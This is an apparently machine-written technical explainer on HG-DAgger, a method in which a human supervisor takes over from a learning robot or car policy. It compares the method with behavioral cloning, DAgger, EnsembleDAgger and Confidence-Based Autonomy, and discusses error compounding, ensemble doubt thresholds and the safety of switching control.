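# HG-DAgger: training robots with human takeovers

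## Learning from demonstrations, and how small errors compound

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated Dataset Aggregation) is a method for training a robot in which a person watches it act and takes over when it goes wrong. For example, a half-trained neural network might be steering a car along a two-lane road when the car drifts towards the edge. The person watching turns the steering wheel, and from then on only the person drives. They bring the car back to the middle of the lane and press a button to let the network resume. A computer records each steering command the person gives, along with the sensor readings at that moment, and the network next trains on these pairs together with the earlier data. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) proposed the method in *HG-DAgger* and tested it in simulation and on a real car with this wheel and button arrangement.

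HG-DAgger modifies DAgger, an older algorithm meant to fix a failure that occurs when a robot learns only from recordings of a skilled human.

### Copying a driver

A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The state is the whole situation, including everything that no sensor picks up, and the observation is the part that reaches the policy. A human driver sees much more through the windscreen than the policy observed in Kelly and colleagues' car. Its observation was seven numbers: the car's distance from the middle of the road, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The policy turned these into a steering angle and a speed.

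The expert is whoever supplies the behavior to copy, usually a person and sometimes a computer program. A label is the expert's action recorded for one observation. Behavioral cloning, the plainest form of learning from demonstrations, collects many such pairs while the expert performs the task and then fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, write the objective as

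$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}} \; \lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs, $s$ is the input, $a$ is the expert's action and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$. If the driver steered 2 degrees to the left and the network outputs 5, that pair contributes a squared error of 9. Training adjusts the weights until the average over all pairs is as small as possible.

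Learning from demonstrations can work surprisingly well. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van from under five minutes of human driving. It then drove the van on paved and unpaved roads at up to 20 miles per hour.

### Why the errors grow

A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recorded pairs show a centered car and a slight movement of the wheel. A network trained on them will reproduce those movements with some small error. On the road, that error might put the car 20 centimeters to the right of where the driver would have been. The observation now differs a little from the training data, so the network's output gets a little worse and moves the car further out. Near the edge of the lane, the car needs a firm turn back towards the middle,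 but the training data contain no examples of one because the driver never went there.

Covariate shift is this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states that the learner (the policy in training) reaches when it acts for itself. Supervised learning normally assumes that the two match. That is reasonable for a spam filter, because its classification of one email does not change the next one, but a policy's output does change its next input. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) encountered the problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, in which a small drone learned to fly through a forest from a human pilot. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was imperfect and sometimes headed straight for a tree from closer than the pilot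 had ever been, and the data contained no examples of the hard turn it needed.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behavioral cloning worsens with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, that the task lasts $T$ steps, and that each step has a cost of at most 1. The policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and a policy that has left the demonstrated path may go on being wrong for all the steps that remain. For a task of 600 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, multiplying the two gives 0.6 mistakes per run, but the extra cost can be as high as 360 in the worst case. Some problems reach this bound, though many tasks stay far below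 it.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple linear controller on a human's steering to drive a kart around a floating track in a racing game. Under behavioral cloning, training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all much alike and none contained a recovery.

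### DAgger

The remedy in that paper was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It gathers labels in the states that the learner itself visits:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. The robot performs the task under a mixture of expert and learner. At each time step a weighted coin toss selects the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's with probability $1-\beta$.
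3. The expert labels every state visited along the way, whichever of the two was in control.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 for some number of rounds and keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the kart game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

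The mixing probability $\beta$ usually starts at 1, so that the expert drives the first round, and then shrinks. If it stayed at 1, the expert would always be in control and DAgger would reduce to behavioral cloning. At $\beta = 0$ the learner makes every move, and the expert's actions are recorded in the dataset but not executed. The theory requires only that the average of $\beta$ approach zero over many rounds. Ross and his coauthors often got the best results by setting it to zero right after the first round. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert, halving $\beta$ each round carried Mario slightly further per stage than dropping it at once (3,030 against 2,980 units, in stages about 4,200 long). The early learners tended to get Mario stuck against an obstacle, which produced a lot of nearly identical data, and an occasional action from the expert freed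 him. With a human expert, values between 0 and 1 cause another problem, because frequent switches of control between person and machine distort the person's actions.

For DAgger, the extra cost over the expert is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. With $u = 5$ and the same one-in-a-thousand error, $uT\epsilon_N$ is 3 for the 600-step task, compared with 360 for the quadratic bound. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because its states include the aftermath of mistakes, and a low error is harder to achieve there.

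The result also rests on several assumptions. Mistakes must be easy to recover from, because if one wrong action ruins the run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Some policy of the chosen type must be able to imitate the expert well across all the collected data. The retraining must be "no-regret", meaning that over the rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The proof ensures this by using a strongly convex loss, which suits a linear controller but not a deep network. The number of rounds must also grow roughly with $uT$, which is 3,000 in the example, while the forest drone had three rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns against reading the bound as a guarantee for any finite amount of data.

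### Does the advantage hold up?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traced the quadratic growth partly to how earlier work trained and analyzed the cloned policy. Behavioral cloning also achieves linear growth if training uses the logarithmic loss (which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability), the expert is deterministic, and a single policy that can represent the expert is used at every time step. Without further assumptions, no interactive method improves on this when expert data is counted in whole trajectories.

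That is a serious objection to DAgger, but it depends on the learner matching the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is feasible for chess moves but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. The result covers every method that learns such a policy from expert recordings alone. It leaves some ways to avoid this growth: policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, diffusion policies (which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers), and demonstrations spread widely enough to cover the neighborhood of the expert's path. Asking the expert to label the states the learner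 itself reaches is another way, since the learner then no longer relies on recordings alone.

How labeling effort is measured also matters. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labeled states instead of trajectories. They proved that a version of DAgger that collects one label per round beats behavioral cloning as long as mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive label does not take too much more effort than a demonstrated one. On several of their simulated walking and running tasks, this version matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

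In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target in clutter. They trained one policy on 26,373 labels from states the expert had visited, and another, using the same network, on the same number of labels from states the learner had visited. In 511 simulated test scenes, the first policy succeeded 66.7% of the time and the second 87.8%. Training on 111,555 expert-state labels, about four times as many, raised success only to 78.8%, so where the labels came from mattered more than how many there were. However, the expert was another neural network with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene. A human labeling a hundred thousand states could get tired, or misjudge some because the video ran too fast.

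### The work of relabeling

DAgger's labels are hard for people to provide. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second robot arm task, at 20 commands per second, leaves a person 600 states to label for each run. For each state, the person must guess the exact movement the arm should have made, in up to six dimensions, without seeing what that movement would have done. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that some of this effort is also wasted, because a poor learner reaches states that a good one would never visit, and DAgger asks for labels for those too.

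While the learner flew the forest drone, the pilot moved a joystick to indicate the correct turn, but the joystick did not control the drone. The pilot could easily choose left or right but found it hard to judge how far to turn without feeling the drone respond, and tended to turn too much, which the learner then began to copy. Ross and colleagues added a line to the camera image that slid sideways with the joystick to show roughly where each command would lead. The pilot's reactions also lagged behind the drone's sudden movements, so the team let the pilot label recorded video afterwards at a third of its real speed. Because the expert's actions cannot be mixed into a flight that is already over, labeling afterwards requires $\beta$ to be zero.

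Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested the quality of labels collected this way. Ten students taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and also labeled 40 of the learner's runs with a mouse on half-speed video. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained the DAgger way. When five of the students tried to reproduce their own game-controller movements in the labeling interface, their labels matched those movements poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

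This result is the reverse of the 2026 clutter experiment's. Both robots pushed objects on a flat surface, but labeling the learner's states gained about 21 percentage points when a program supplied the labels and lost about 20 when people did. The robots, networks and amounts of data differ too much to attribute the whole reversal to human labels. Laskey and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the learner's mistakes led it into positions requiring complicated maneuvers, which are harder to learn from any labels. Still, with a correlation of 0.22, it is hard to conclude that the students were passing on what they knew.

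The drone team had also let the pilot take control or force a landing when a crash was near. They meant this as a safety measure, and it departed slightly from the algorithm because it kept the learner out of some states that the pilot would have labeled under DAgger. HG-DAgger gets its labels from the takeovers. It records the person's actions only while they are driving and can feel the vehicle respond. Li and Zhang remark that a short stretch of such driving may well take less effort than labeling each of its states one by one, though they leave measuring that effort to future work.

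## The HG-DAgger procedure, step by step

HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's cycle of running the learner, collecting labels and retraining, but a human supervisor watches the learner and decides from moment to moment which of them controls the robot. In the original paper, Kelly and colleagues call the supervisor the expert and the learner the novice. Their procedure produces a trained policy and a number that should separate the situations the policy can handle from those it probably cannot.

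### The training loop

The supervisor first performs the task alone, and a first policy trains on the recording by behavioral cloning. A fixed number of rounds follows. Each round consists of one or more rollouts, which are single runs of the robot, and then a retraining:

1. The learner controls the robot and the supervisor watches.
2. When the supervisor judges that the learner has entered an unsafe state, they take over. From then on only their commands reach the robot.
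3. The supervisor steers the robot back to a safe and stable state. At every time step of this correction, the computer stores the observation together with the supervisor's action.
4. The supervisor hands control back and the learner carries on, until the next takeover or the end of the rollout.
5. After the last rollout of the round, the new labels join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.

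At each takeover, the computer also logs how uncertain the learner is. These entries don't affect the policy, and the procedure uses them only at the end, to compute the threshold.

Cloning comes first because the learner's behavior determines which states the supervisor can correct. An untrained network would steer almost at random, and the supervisor would spend the session correcting it in states that a trained policy never visits. The starting policy does not have to be good, though. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) used the HG-DAgger loop to teach a two-armed robot two industrial tasks, starting from 12 demonstrations for one and 10 for the other. The cloned policies completed the tasks 39% and 33% of the time, which was enough to begin correcting them.

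The initial recording shows how the task normally goes, and the corrections show how to recover after straying from that. The person has uninterrupted control in both, so Kelly and colleagues expect labels of similar quality. The supervisor takes over less often as the learner improves, so the supply of corrections shrinks during training.

Kelly and colleagues' pseudocode trains the next policy on the collected data but doesn't specify whether training continues from the previous weights or starts from scratch. Wu and his coauthors did both. They kept training the same network between rounds so that the supervisor could quickly see what still went wrong, and at the end they trained a new one from scratch, which was their best policy.

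### The gate in symbols

The gate is whatever decides, at each moment, whether the learner or the human controls the robot. In HG-DAgger it is the supervisor's judgment. Kelly and colleagues write $x_t$ for the full state at time step $t$ and $\mathcal{P}$ for the permitted set, the states in which the supervisor is content to leave the learner in control. The gate is then

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}]$$

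The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so $g$ is 1 outside the permitted set, where the human drives. During round $i$, the robot as a whole follows the rollout policy

$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1 - g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human's way of acting, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the learner's current policy ($N$ for novice), and $o_t$ is the learner's observation. The formula is a weighted average whose weights are always 0 or 1, so either the human or the learner has full control at each step. DAgger's coin toss fits the same formula, with a random draw in place of $g$.

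The data collected in round $i$ are

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{\,(o_t,\, \pi_H(x_t)) \;:\; x_t \in \xi_i \text{ and } g(x_t) = 1 \,\}$$

where $\xi_i$ stands for all the rollouts of the round strung together. The observation $o_t$ equals $\mathcal{O}(x_t)$, with $\mathcal{O}$ as the function that turns a state into an observation. In words, for every time step at which the human had control, the dataset gains one pair: what the learner would have observed, and what the human did.

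The human's action depends on $x_t$ and the learner's only on $o_t$, because the driver sees more than the seven numbers the learner receives. This can produce misleading labels. For example, if the driver swerves around a pothole that no sensor detects, the dataset gains a sharp turn on what looks like a clear road to the learner. More corrections like this would not help, because the learner's input is the same with or without the pothole.

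Some later papers drop the distinction. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a policy for folding clothes, treats both the human and the learner as functions of the observation in its version of the formula. That is accurate only if the operator works from the same camera images, joint readings and verbal instruction as the robot.

The formulas also simplify what a supervisor does. Nobody writes down the permitted set, and two supervisors watching the same car may well disagree about where it ends. Under the formulas, the gate would return control as soon as the car re-entered the permitted set, even if it was still pointing towards the edge of the road. In practice, supervisors keep driving until the car is stable, so a correction usually includes some states in which they would not have taken over.

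Stalls are also a poor fit for a gate that depends only on the robot's present state. A robot gripper that hovers above a cable for one second may be about to grasp it, but after twenty seconds it is stuck, although its position has not changed. To cover stalls, a gate would need to track how long the robot had been in that state. The Meituan Robotics Team's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a policy for desktop tasks such as plugging in a network cable. Operators take over from the policy when it stalls, as well as when it makes an error or moves unsafely.

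### Doubt

During training, safety depends on the supervisor, so Kelly and colleagues advise against using the method where people cannot recognize and react to danger quickly. After training, the policy runs without a supervisor, and the log of takeovers indicates where it is likely to fail.

It relies on the learner being an ensemble, a collection of neural networks that all learn the same task. Where training examples are plentiful, the networks give nearly the same answer. Far from any example, the data no longer hold them together and their answers spread out. Kelly and colleagues measure this spread with the covariance matrix $C_t$ of the networks' outputs. For the car's policy, with its two outputs, the matrix has two rows and two columns. Its main diagonal holds the variance of the steering angles and the variance of the speeds. The remaining entries describe whether disagreement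 about one goes along with disagreement about the other, and the method ignores them. Doubt is the length of the diagonal, taken as a vector:

$$d_N(o_t) = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

HG-DAgger computes doubt by squaring the variances of the outputs, adding them and taking the square root. The variances of an angle and a speed have different units, so the result depends on how the outputs are scaled, and a doubt of 0.05 on one robot can't be compared with a doubt of 0.05 on another.

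The measure of doubt comes from *EnsembleDAgger*, a 2018 paper by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, two of whom also co-wrote the HG-DAgger paper. In EnsembleDAgger, a computed rule operates the gate. The learner may act only if its doubt is below one threshold and its action differs from the expert's by less than another. The user must set both thresholds by hand. The term "permitted set" comes from the same paper, where it meant the states in which such a rule lets the learner act. HG-DAgger has a person operate the gate instead, then uses that person's takeovers to find a threshold for doubt.

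High doubt is likely to go with high risk for two reasons. The learner has seen few examples of high-doubt states, so it will probably act badly in them. Experts also tend to avoid danger, so the states missing from their recordings are more likely to be close to it. HG-DAgger weakens the second reason because its corrections begin in the states that a careful driver avoids. After a few rounds, the training data includes examples from the edge of the road, and the networks may agree there. But an ensemble can agree on a wrong action, so low doubt at the edge is justified only if the networks have learned to steer away from it.

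### The threshold

Kelly and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to the mean of the last quarter of the doubts logged at takeovers. For a log $\mathcal{I}$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is a multiple of four, that is

$$\tau = \frac{4}{n} \sum_{i = 3n/4 + 1}^{n} \mathcal{I}[i]$$

(The formula printed in the paper starts the sum one entry earlier, so with eight entries it would add three and divide by two. The wording of the text is clear that the last 25% count.)

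Late takeovers matter most because $\tau$ has to suit the finished policy. In the early rounds the ensemble has trained on less data, and the doubts logged then come from a policy that has since been replaced. The last quarter is a compromise, since using only the last few takeovers would bring the threshold closer to the finished policy but base it on only a handful of values. Even so, none of the logged values come from the finished policy, because the algorithm trains it after the final rollout.

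With the threshold in hand, one can compute an estimate of the permitted set:

$$\hat{\mathcal{P}} = \{\, x_t \mid d_N(\mathcal{O}(x_t)) \le \tau \,\}$$

Any state can be checked for membership in $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$, including states that nobody has driven through, whereas $\mathcal{P}$ exists only in the supervisor's judgment. Kelly and colleagues used $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ to assess the finished policy, by checking whether the policy drove worse outside the set and whether the set matched the free parts of the road. They did not use it to switch control, but they suggest as future work that a robot in use could pass control to a more cautious controller whenever its doubt rises above $\tau$.

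### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a supervisor trains a driving policy for four rounds, each with one rollout of 1,000 time steps. In the fourth rollout, the supervisor takes over twice and drives for 60 steps each time, which yields 120 labels. The learner drives the other 880 steps, which yield no labels. DAgger would have required labels for all 1,000 steps. The intervention rate, the share of time steps under human control, is 12%.

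At the first of these two takeovers, the networks' steering outputs have a variance of 0.04 and their speed outputs a variance of 0.03. The doubt is

$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.03^2} = \sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$$

At the second takeover, the doubt is 0.07. The supervisor also took over twice in each earlier round, so the log now holds eight doubts: 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.09, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07. $\tau$ is the mean of the last quarter of the log (0.05 and 0.07), which is 0.06. The mean of all eight would have been about 0.08, because the first policies had higher doubts.

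The example also shows a weakness of using a mean as the threshold. A state with a doubt of 0.05 falls inside the estimated permitted set, even though the supervisor took over in a state with that same doubt. Any average has this problem, because some of the values must lie at or below it. A threshold just below the smallest logged doubt would avoid the problem but would also mark more harmless states as dangerous.

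### Confidence-Based Autonomy

Kelly and colleagues consider Confidence-Based Autonomy the method closest to their own. Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe it in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, which first appeared in a journal in 2009. A human teacher can correct the learner whenever they see a mistake, as in HG-DAgger, but the learner can also stop and ask for help.

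The learner asks the teacher for help in unfamiliar and ambiguous states. A state counts as unfamiliar if its distance to the most similar state in the training data is more than three times the average distance between neighboring training examples. A state is ambiguous if the teacher has chosen different actions in situations that look alike to the learner. To detect ambiguity, the algorithm checks whether the confidence of the classifier that selects the actions is below a threshold, which is the classifier's average confidence on the held-out examples it got wrong. Chernova and Veloso use both tests because a classifier can be confident where it has no data. For example, if the training examples form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring.

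Kelly and colleagues call the factor of three ad hoc and present learning $\tau$ from takeovers as an improvement. Their criticism is fair for the distance test, but they don't mention how the algorithm sets its confidence threshold. It derives that threshold from the classifier's errors and adjusts it as the data grow.

Confidence-Based Autonomy also handles corrections differently. If the learner drives too close behind another car, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes, and the algorithm applies that label to the earlier state where the learner chose to go straight. HG-DAgger's labels begin at the takeover, so they show how to get out of trouble but don't correct the decision that led to it. Labeling an earlier decision is easy in Chernova and Veloso's task because the only actions are to stay in lane, move left or move right. If the action were a steering angle, the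 teacher would have to guess the right value, and such guesses are what make DAgger's labels unreliable.

Their experiment gives some idea of what HG-DAgger loses by not letting the robot ask. A simulated car drove at a fixed 60 miles per hour through slower traffic on a highway, and the learner trained in several ways, always beginning with the same 300 demonstrations:

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations in total | Collisions during training | Share of time in collision after training |
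|---|---|---|---|
| The learner, by asking | 504 | not given | 1.9% |
| The teacher, by correcting | 547 | 278 | 0% |
| Both | 703 | 188 | 0% |

Without the teacher's corrections, the learner never eliminated its last collisions. Most of these happened when it merged too close to another car. It was fully confident in these merges, so it never requested help. Without the learner's requests, training needed about 150 fewer demonstrations but caused 48% more collisions, and the teacher had to watch the whole time. With both, requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations, mostly early on, while corrections made up 73% of the last hundred.

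The row with corrections alone is the closest to HG-DAgger. It suggests that letting only the human decide when to take over makes good use of demonstrations but leads to more accidents during training. This evidence is weak because the only teacher was one of the authors, and the simulation ran at less than half its normal speed when the teacher had to catch every mistake unaided.

Kelly and colleagues also object that requests make control jump back and forth between person and machine, as in DAgger. This was hardly a problem in Chernova and Veloso's experiment, because the simulator paused at every request. Their algorithm assumes that the robot can wait, which is often true of a robot arm above a table but not of a moving car.

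### The parts that later users kept

People who use HG-DAgger today generally mean the human gate and the corrections, without the doubt measure or its threshold $\tau$. As early as 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues summarized the method as a human gate whose corrections are added to the dataset, without an ensemble or threshold. RoboCopilot's version of the algorithm has the same form. *DeMaVLA* repeats the gate, the rollout policy and the definition of the collected data almost symbol for symbol, but leaves out everything to do with uncertainty. *Meituan-Robotics-0* does the same, but adds a filter that keeps corrections only from successful runs. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares a new method with an HG-DAgger baseline that also consists of human takeovers and the aggregation of their data.

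Software for this work follows the same pattern. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* is the manual for a tool that runs trained policies on real robots. By default, the tool's DAgger mode records only the stretches under human control. The space bar pauses the policy, and the tab key starts and ends a correction. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a guide to training a common type of robot arm, has the user clone a policy first and then save only the human's steps. It recommends monitoring the training error and the number of stored samples, but doesn't include a measure of the policy's uncertainty.

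None of these sources explains why it leaves doubt out, but the computing required is a likely reason. Menda and colleagues' ensemble for balancing a pendulum consisted of ten small networks. The model in *DeMaVLA* has 6.6 billion adjustable weights, and an ensemble of ten would mean training and storing ten copies and running all of them at every decision. Disagreement is also harder to interpret in a task with several good solutions, such as folding a shirt, where two networks may differ because each has learned a different method. Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state. A team that only wants a better policy also loses nothing by skipping $\tau$, since it has no influence on training.

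Omitting $\tau$ removes the warning it was meant to give once the supervisor has gone. It also means that a 2026 result for "HG-DAgger" on a robot arm is evidence about human takeovers but not about the doubt metric.

Methods in which the robot calls for help still use ensemble disagreement. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses the variance across an ensemble to judge how novel a state is, and this is one of its two signals for calling the supervisor. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares HG-DAgger, in which the person intervenes whenever they see fit, with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when its networks disagree.

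## Who should switch control: chance, the robot or the human

HG-DAgger is human-gated, meaning that the human decides when to switch control. Standard DAgger chooses who is in control at random at every time step. Robot-gated methods, such as EnsembleDAgger, switch control based on a signal that the robot computes.

Kelly and colleagues make three claims against switching control at random. People give worse labels when their actions affect the robot late or not at all. Frequent switching can destabilize a robot that either the person or the learner could have kept stable alone. And an untrained learner is dangerous whenever it has control. In their experiments, they mostly compared the trained policies, which gives only indirect evidence about these claims, so much of the support has to come from other research.

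### Labeling without control

In the clearest measurement, by Laskey and colleagues, ten students trained better policies by demonstrating a task than by labeling the learner's runs afterwards. Other tests in the same paper help explain the difference. They used a simulated grid of 15 by 15 squares, where a program that knew the best move supplied every label. Labeling the learner's states worked better than demonstrating when the learner was a simple linear model, and equally well when it was a deep decision tree. With the decision tree, the two methods worked equally well even when the program's labels were random 30% of the time. So, at least in a world this small, labeling the learner's states isn't inherently worse than demonstrating, even with occasional random errors.

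With real students, the policies trained on labeled video made errors about 60% larger on held-out data than the policies trained on demonstrations. Inconsistent labels or harder maneuvers would each explain this, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) suggests that labels given while watching a slowed recording may not capture whether the person meant a slight course correction or a sharp turn.

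The students' labels never moved the robot, so the study did not test delayed effects. Those would arise when $\beta$, the probability that the expert's action is executed, lies between 0 and 1. The driver's commands then take effect only some of the time, and the car seems slow to respond, which Kelly and colleagues call perceived actuator lag. They cite research on powered wheelchairs and remotely operated robot arms for the general point that people are sensitive to small delays, but in their own experiment the lag is a hypothesis. DAgger's learning curves became unstable in the later rounds, when $\beta$ was low, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that lag had spoiled the labels. They did not compare those labels with the same driver's actions in full control. A lower $\beta$ also takes the car into worse states, which could have made learning harder even with perfect labels.

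### The coin toss in numbers

Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger for five rounds, starting with $\beta = 0.85$ and multiplying it by 0.85 after each round. Once the human has control, each new toss ends the run with probability $1-\beta$, so a run of human control lasts on average

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

steps. By the same reasoning, a run of learner control lasts $1/\beta$ steps. Control changes hands whenever two successive tosses differ, which happens with probability $2\beta(1-\beta)$.

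| Round | $\beta$ | Average run of human control | Average run of learner control | Switches per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 6.7 steps | 1.2 steps | about 255 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3.6 steps | 1.4 steps | about 401 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.6 steps | 1.6 steps | about 474 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.1 steps | 1.9 steps | about 499 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.8 steps | 2.3 steps | about 494 |

A supervisor who takes over twice in 1,000 steps, as in the invented example of the previous section, causes four switches.

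At 20 steps per second, a typical rate for a robot arm, the average run of human control would last a third of a second in the first round and less than a tenth of a second in the fifth. Nobody can follow changes that fast, so the steering wheel would seem to the driver to work only some of the time. In the fifth round, a new command would take effect after an average of 1.25 steps, or about 0.06 seconds. The driver's weaker control seems more serious than this short delay, because the learner's action replaces 56% of the driver's commands.

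A natural response is to steer harder. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot trying to steady an aircraft overcorrects and then has to correct again. They cite work by McRuer from the 1990s, and add that pilots who notice that an automatic system has reduced their control often respond more strongly, so the pilot and the system work against each other. This evidence comes from aviation, and Kelly and colleagues didn't measure whether their driver overcorrected.

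Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, trained a four-legged robot to scoop up balls with a net attached to its body. Under EnsembleDAgger, the learner kept control early in each run and moved wrongly. The human gets control only when their action differs enough from the learner's, so the operator deliberately exaggerated their commands to get control back. When control switched, the robot suddenly followed an exaggerated command and hit the walls. This is the overreaction that Kelly and colleagues feared, although here the robot decided when to switch control, and it happened in a single training run with one operator.

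Kobayashi's own method avoids switching by blending the human's action with the actions proposed by the learner's ensemble. All three of its training runs, each with 30 minutes of interaction, were safe. The resulting policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests, while the policies trained with EnsembleDAgger never did.

### Two stable controllers, one unstable robot

The claim about stability is partly a mathematical fact, for which Kelly and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Branicky on switched systems. A small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose that two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe how far a machine is from where it should be, so that both should be zero. At each step, controller A and controller B change them as follows:

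$$A:\; (x, y) \to (0.5x + 2y,\; 0.5y) \qquad B:\; (x, y) \to (0.5x,\; 2x + 0.5y)$$

Either controller alone brings both numbers to zero, after a temporary rise in one of them. If the controllers alternate at every step, starting with A from $x = y = 1$, the numbers are 1.25 and 5.25 after two steps and about 5.6 and 23.6 after four. They keep growing about 4.5-fold every two steps, because each controller leaves the numbers in a state where the other causes a large temporary rise. If each controller instead keeps control for five steps at a time, the numbers shrink to about 40% of their size every ten steps.

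Mathematically, longer turns can therefore make switching between some pairs of controllers stable, which is a reason to let the human decide when to switch instead of switching at random. But nobody in this literature seems to have checked whether a driver and a partly trained network are such a pair.

### Danger during training

Menda and colleagues point out that the coin toss lets the learner act with probability $1-\beta$ even when it proposes something highly unsafe. If avoiding a parked car takes ten uninterrupted steps of human steering, the chance of getting all ten is about 20% when $\beta = 0.85$ and about 1 in 3,400 when $\beta = 0.44$.

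The safety claim is the easiest to accept without an experiment, but how much safer a human gate is remains less clear. In the first round of the coin toss, the learner rarely has control for more than a step or two, so it has little time to do damage. Under a human gate, it drives alone until somebody stops it, so it has far more time to make mistakes if the supervisor looks away for three seconds. The coin toss becomes the more dangerous of the two as $\beta$ falls.

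Kelly and colleagues do not report how many collisions or near misses occurred during training under either method. On the real car, the obstacles were simulated and a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout, so the person at the auxiliary steering wheel was never the only protection.

A schedule that keeps $\beta$ high for longer would give the human more authority and make training safer, but it would also bring the method closer to behavioral cloning, with its compounding errors. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose a good value of $\beta$ in advance. Searching for one on a real car would be expensive and would require running bad policies, and there may be no value that keeps training safe enough while also sufficiently limiting compounding errors.

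### Letting the robot call for help

The early robot-gated methods aimed instead to reduce the expert's work. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network, the safety classifier, to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When the classifier predicts that it would, the expert drives. The learner regains control as soon as the classifier predicts a small enough difference, and only the states marked as unsafe enter the training data.

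The expert was a rule-based program in a racing simulator. Standard DAgger asked the expert for an action up to 39 times as often as SafeDAgger did to collect a training set of the same size. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy drove perfectly on three test tracks. Zhang and Cho also trained a classifier to predict the difference between the policy's and the expert's actions one second ahead, and saw a similar trend. A human expert would need a warning like this because people, unlike programs, can't take the wheel instantly.

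EnsembleDAgger (2018) returns control to the learner as soon as the learner's doubt and the difference between its action and the expert's are both below their thresholds again. Menda and colleagues added the doubt test because a learner can agree with the expert by chance. They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum, where they let each test approve the same number of states. The doubt test alone approved states clustered around the training data, while the difference test alone approved scattered states, some of them in dangerous regions where the learner's action happened to match the expert's.

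On a simulated running robot, the doubt test alone also trained better learners than the difference test alone, for the same loss of performance during training. Combining the tests made training even safer, but improved the learner only slightly, and at just one of the settings tried. With the combined test, a human expert must keep supplying actions even while the learner drives, because the robot needs them to compute the difference. This brings back much of the labeling work that HG-DAgger avoids.

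#### The cost of a switch

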